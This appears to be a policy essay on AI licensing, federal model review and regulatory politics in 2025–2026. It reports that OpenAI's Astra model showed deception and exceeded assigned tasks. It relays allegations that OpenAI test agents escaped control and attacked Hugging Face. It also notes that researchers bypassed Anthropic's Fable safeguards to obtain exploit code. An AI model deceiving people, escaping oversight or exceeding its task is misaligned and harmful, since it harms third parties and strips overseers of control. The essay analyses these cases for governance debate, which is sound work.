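Anthropic's staged release shows that a company can take costly precautions without a licensing law, though it is weaker evidence of why the company took them. Melugin credits conscience and customers, but companies also face lawsuits and state laws. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices align with California's law on frontier AI and a European Union code.

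OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence for her. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. The company had paused parts of its work on Astra in August. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

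Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the September decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making it. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. This counts against Melugin's theory, because these customers were threatening to punish OpenAI for being careful. Jackson also expected companies behind in the race, such as Google and Meta, to feel strong pressure to release models despite safety concerns.

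Competition can also weaken a careful company's standards. OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that it may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A licensing law could reduce this pressure by holding every American developer to the same minimum standards.

The strongest evidence against relying on companies is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days. It says that OpenAI had removed or omitted safeguards for the tests, missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than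 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety.

If the main facts are right, the attack meets Melugin's demand for an actual market failure. Hugging Face was harmed by tests it had not agreed to, much as a town downstream is harmed by a factory's waste. Customers could not discipline OpenAI for poor monitoring because they could not see it.

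California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and in May 2023 Altman had proposed testing whether a model could escape onto outside computers. People had therefore predicted this general kind of danger, though not when or how it would happen. But an official might not have caught what OpenAI's own staff missed. Approval before release, as in Smith's Boeing comparison, would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. A licence to train models might have helped if it had required secure test environments and outside checks on them.

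A defender of Melugin could reply that the lawsuit shows existing law being applied to AI. California is suing under its general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, neither of which was written for AI. But the suit came four months after the attack, and the state complains that OpenAI gave it little more than public information and redacted messages in response to its subpoenas. An official who controlled OpenAI's licence would have had more leverage.

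Liability could still address some of AI's dangers. The Center for AI Policy wants both licensing and a rule that makes developers automatically liable when their models cause more than $100 million in tangible damage. It argues that any detailed standard of care could become obsolete within a few years. Automatic liability fits well with Melugin's doubts about foresight because no official has to predict anything, though she has not proposed it in these writings and interviews. However, a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

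### What Melugin wants instead

Melugin's most specific proposal is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In 2025 she and Alex Reinauer signed comments that CEI sent to the White House's science office. They called preemption of state AI rules "likely the single best thing Congress could do" for AI in the United States. They counted about 1,000 AI bills that states had passed or were considering, and argued that the Constitution makes Congress responsible for interstate commerce.

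She had made the same complaint that July, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. On the radio she said "only the big guys can afford to comply with 50 different rulebooks", according to *White House AI Strategy Garners Praise and Caution From Tech Policy Expert*, published by Chicago's Morning Answer. This is the fixed-cost argument against licensing, applied to state law. In a statement published by CEI, she called the plan "a mixed bag". She praised its opposition to state regulation but said it placed "too much faith in what can be predicted and funded efficiently". She was consistent in applying her doubts about foresight to a Republican administration that wanted to promote AI.

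Congress had just rejected a broad form of preemption. The House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2025). LawAI, a legal research group, says the provision would have eliminated almost all state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". Senators had added an exception for laws of general application, so a case like California's might have survived. In its comments, CEI asks for a "uniform federal framework" but does not say what the framework should require, so it is hard to tell whether Melugin wants one set of rules or very few rules.

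Preemption is also in tension with her faith in trial and error, because states can try different rules and learn from the results. Her best answer is that California's rules can affect users everywhere, because few developers would build a separate model for one state. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* argues that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with differing state rules. But many of those manufacturers are large, so the comparison does not establish what compliance would cost a small AI developer.

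Most of CEI's comments concern antitrust, but one request bears on safety. CEI wanted officials to write new guidelines on when competitors may work together, to replace those the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew in December 2024. AI companies that want to share warnings or agree on common tests need to know that officials will not treat this as collusion. OpenAI has said it will develop voluntary standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. It also backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, so it evidently did not think voluntary standards were enough.

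### Wheeler's regulator without licences

Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article against AI licensing, draws on his experience as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The FCC regulates radio, television and telephone networks, and oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Wheeler says broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but the industry got those conditions weakened or removed, and the licences ended up protecting the businesses that held them.

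He also doubts that officials could enforce AI licences. During his time at the FCC, the agency shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up, because anyone can download and modify an open-source model.

Melugin could agree with him up to this point, but Wheeler considers Altman's 2023 plan "two-thirds of the right idea" and would keep its safety standards and new agency. Companies, government and civil society would draft the standards together, and the agency would approve and enforce them. The standards would apply to every AI provider, large or small, and would govern a product's effects instead of its design. His example is the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. The FCC required it to meet limits on radio interference but did not tell the manufacturer how to build it.

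Standards of this kind require less foresight than design rules because officials only need to decide which results are unacceptable. They offer less protection against irreversible harm if the agency acts only after a bad result. If products must pass a test before sale, the system becomes more like preclearance and regains some of the drawbacks of licensing.

Given Wheeler's proposal, the case against licences does not by itself settle whether there should be an AI agency. To reject his agency too, Melugin has to rely on her claim that the 435 existing agencies have enough authority. Wheeler, who ran one of them, found that statutes written for the industrial age were often insufficient for digital technology. The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack does little to support her claim, because a state attorney general brought it under state law.

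## Does the federal review of AI models begun in 2026 amount to licensing?

The Trump administration set up a review of the most capable AI models in June 2026, when Congress had passed no licensing law. President Trump's order of 2 June made the review voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, and Melugin approved of that restraint. Ten days later, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

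### From Mythos to the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities.

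Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then floated the idea of licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. Technology companies and other White House officials objected, and the idea did not last. Liccardo (2026), in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, complained that the administration had suggested a ban on releasing unsafe models "only to quickly backtrack". (Sam Liccardo is a California Democrat in the House.)

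The order that Trump planned to sign on 21 May was already voluntary, but he withdrew it at the last minute. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that it would slow America in its race with China, according to *Noteworthy* (2026), an annotated text of the final order by researchers at the Center for a New American Security. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30.

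The order covers only one danger, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, and the tests behind the decision are secret. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.

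Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only how officials may read that section, not any powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out that the order does not settle what happens when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is covered.

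The CSIS analysts expected the order to change little. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. One of the analysts, Aalok Mehta, had defended licensing in 2023 while at OpenAI.

### What Melugin and Crews said about the order

CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, published the same day, contains comments by Melugin and her colleague Wayne Crews. In her two-sentence comment, Melugin said the order "wisely stops short" of making licences compulsory but could still lead to regulatory overreach later. She asked Congress to consider carefully how to balance safety with innovation and competitiveness. She did not say which part of the order worried her.

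Crews, who studies regulation, also welcomed the rejection of licensing and preclearance. His worry, a different one, was that the government might use a voluntary scheme to decide which models count as frontier models, pick "trusted partners" and coordinate releases. He feared that cooperation on cybersecurity would turn into industrial policy, in which the state steers an industry and favours some firms. He also argued that the government cannot judge AI safety neutrally, because it funds, buys and regulates AI and uses it in war.

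Melugin warned that a voluntary scheme could grow into compulsory regulation, while Crews warned that it could do harm even if it stayed voluntary. The law firm Skadden raised the same possibility as Melugin, though without her alarm, telling clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight".

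### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received a directive under export-control law that barred any foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

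The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned that it came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government never published a case of its own.

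On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic would no longer need an export licence. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Fable returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks offline.

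Some observers suspected a political motive. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought guarantees against their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher's post arguing that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, it should expect a government to believe it.

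Within two weeks, events seemed to support Melugin's warning about overreach. However, she had warned about future regulation, and the Commerce Department issued its June directive under powers it already had. In 2023 she had doubted that existing agencies lacked the authority to deal with AI. The directive supports her doubt, though hardly in a way she would welcome. It also applied to a company whose staged release she cited on Chicago radio that month as an example of corporate caution.

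### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company instead began with a preview for about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for a month. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

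OpenAI described all this as voluntary. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a milder process than Altman's memo does, with OpenAI sharing names and officials giving feedback. But the company clearly disliked the process. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch.

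### Did review become compulsory in effect?

The two best-developed arguments that the review amounted to licensing come from opposite political sides. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). He dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks this was worse, because an agency acting under a statute would have to publish its reasons, hear appeals and stay within powers set by Congress. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private over evidence it had received only verbally.

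Adam Conner makes the progressive case that the review amounts to licensing in the Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the president had taken control of what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, without authority from Congress. He worries most that a president could abuse this control, for example by secretly naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other, or by holding back a company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

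Conner and Londoño disagree about the remedy. Conner wants Congress to give the executive branch explicit power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Londoño also wants a statute, but one that covers only significant risks and leaves industry to lead. Anthropic is closer to Conner, because it says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

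Londoño also claims that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic had cooperated. By its own account, it worked with the US government and others on thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. The case suggests instead that cooperating did not protect the company. Better evidence of compulsion comes from Politico, which reported that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If those requests came before the directive, the government used its legal powers after asking failed, and OpenAI would have had reason to take that into account.

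In June and July, these two companies needed official permission to put particular models on general release, which was preclearance in effect. It was not quite licensing, because neither company risked losing its right to develop other models, and Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout. Two cases in one month are also weak evidence of a system, especially since the order's framework did not exist yet.

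Some critics thought the scheme was too weak. Chilukuri called it "untenable" for national security to depend on the goodwill of a few companies that can decline to take part. Matthew Ferren, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen), expected the leading companies to volunteer anyway, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". A company that volunteers for that reason is under pressure, as is almost any firm that deals with a regulator.

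### Did it favour incumbents?

Whether the review is compulsory is a separate question from whether it favours some companies, and the evidence on favouritism is mixed. The administration finished its framework by 1 August but showed it only to a select group of technology companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the discussions. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, and the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it.

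More than two dozen groups warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a framework known only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, but did not include CEI. Stan (2026) made the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, arguing that a small developer that cannot read the rules cannot prepare for a review or tell investors how long one might take.

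The known burdens, however, fell on incumbents. Anthropic lost its best public model for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI had to delay a launch. Developers well below the frontier had no models to submit. That could change depending on how the NSA sets its threshold. James Sanders of CNAS noted that a fixed threshold would cover a growing share of models as more developers reached it, while a rising one would cover only the most advanced. A fixed threshold would be harder on challengers, and they may not know which kind the NSA uses because the process is secret.

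The June events fit Crews's fear of official favouritism better than the usual story of large firms shutting out small ones. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the Amazon report described, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Fable was offline. Whatever the motive, the directive helped one incumbent at another's expense. The choice of early customers could distort other markets too, since a bank that gets a powerful security tool first has an advantage over its competitors. (The order does ask agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate.)

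There is stronger evidence that incumbents are helping to write the rules. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", or ways round a model's safeguards. It hopes this work will become the basis of rules for the whole industry. Other developers may join the effort, but four very large companies started it.

### The scheme and the bills by December 2026

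The administration moved back towards self-regulation in the autumn. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls. Cato reacted much more warmly than it had in July. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called the voluntary document "in many ways a positive step" but noted that other questions remained open. The commitment makes the case for a standing licensing system weaker than it looked in the summer, although the Commerce Department still has the powers it used in June.

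Several proposals were before Congress, which appears to have passed none by early December 2026. Conner cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at rules for frontier models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on the draft that would let the government block releases. According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft from June would create a federal framework and temporarily displace some state AI laws.

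Liccardo's plan comes closest to what Melugin has asked for. CAISI would identify the industry's best safety practices, and a model that met them would be protected from state-law liability for the type of risk those practices address. A developer could ignore the standard and still release its model. Melugin would probably like the preemption and the absence of a licence, but she might object to officials deciding which practices are best.

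### Legal limits on a real licensing law

If Congress wanted to require approval before release, the law would have to survive in court. Mark and Scher (2025) examined the obstacles in *Governing AI R&D*. Both work at organisations concerned with AI safety and favour restricting dangerous models, so their concessions to the other side carry some weight.

The First Amendment is the most obvious obstacle. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms used to train models, because people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because weights instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. Their main precedent is a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle, whose inventor objected to needing a licence under arms-export law. A district court sided with him, treating his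 software as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version a machine reads. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question is still open.

Even if models count as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold approval rules. Courts almost always strike down a "classic" prior restraint, in which the government forbids someone to publish something. They are more tolerant of an administrative one, in which a permit system has procedures that protect the applicant. On this reasoning, courts would be more likely to uphold a licensing law with clear criteria and a right of appeal than the secret framework of 2026 if it became compulsory.

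Administrative law is the harder problem, because under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules would therefore require new legislation. If they are right, Trump gave up little when he disclaimed mandatory licensing, since he probably could not have imposed it by order alone. It is less clear whether export-control law allows the government to recall a model from the American public, and Anthropic settled its dispute by negotiation.

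Even under a new law, the agency would still have to write detailed rules, and Mark and Scher name the constraints on rulemaking as the largest obstacle to approval regulation. They fear the procedure is too slow for AI, and Melugin made a similar point in 2023. They also advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because a company could demand a fair procedure before the government took it away.
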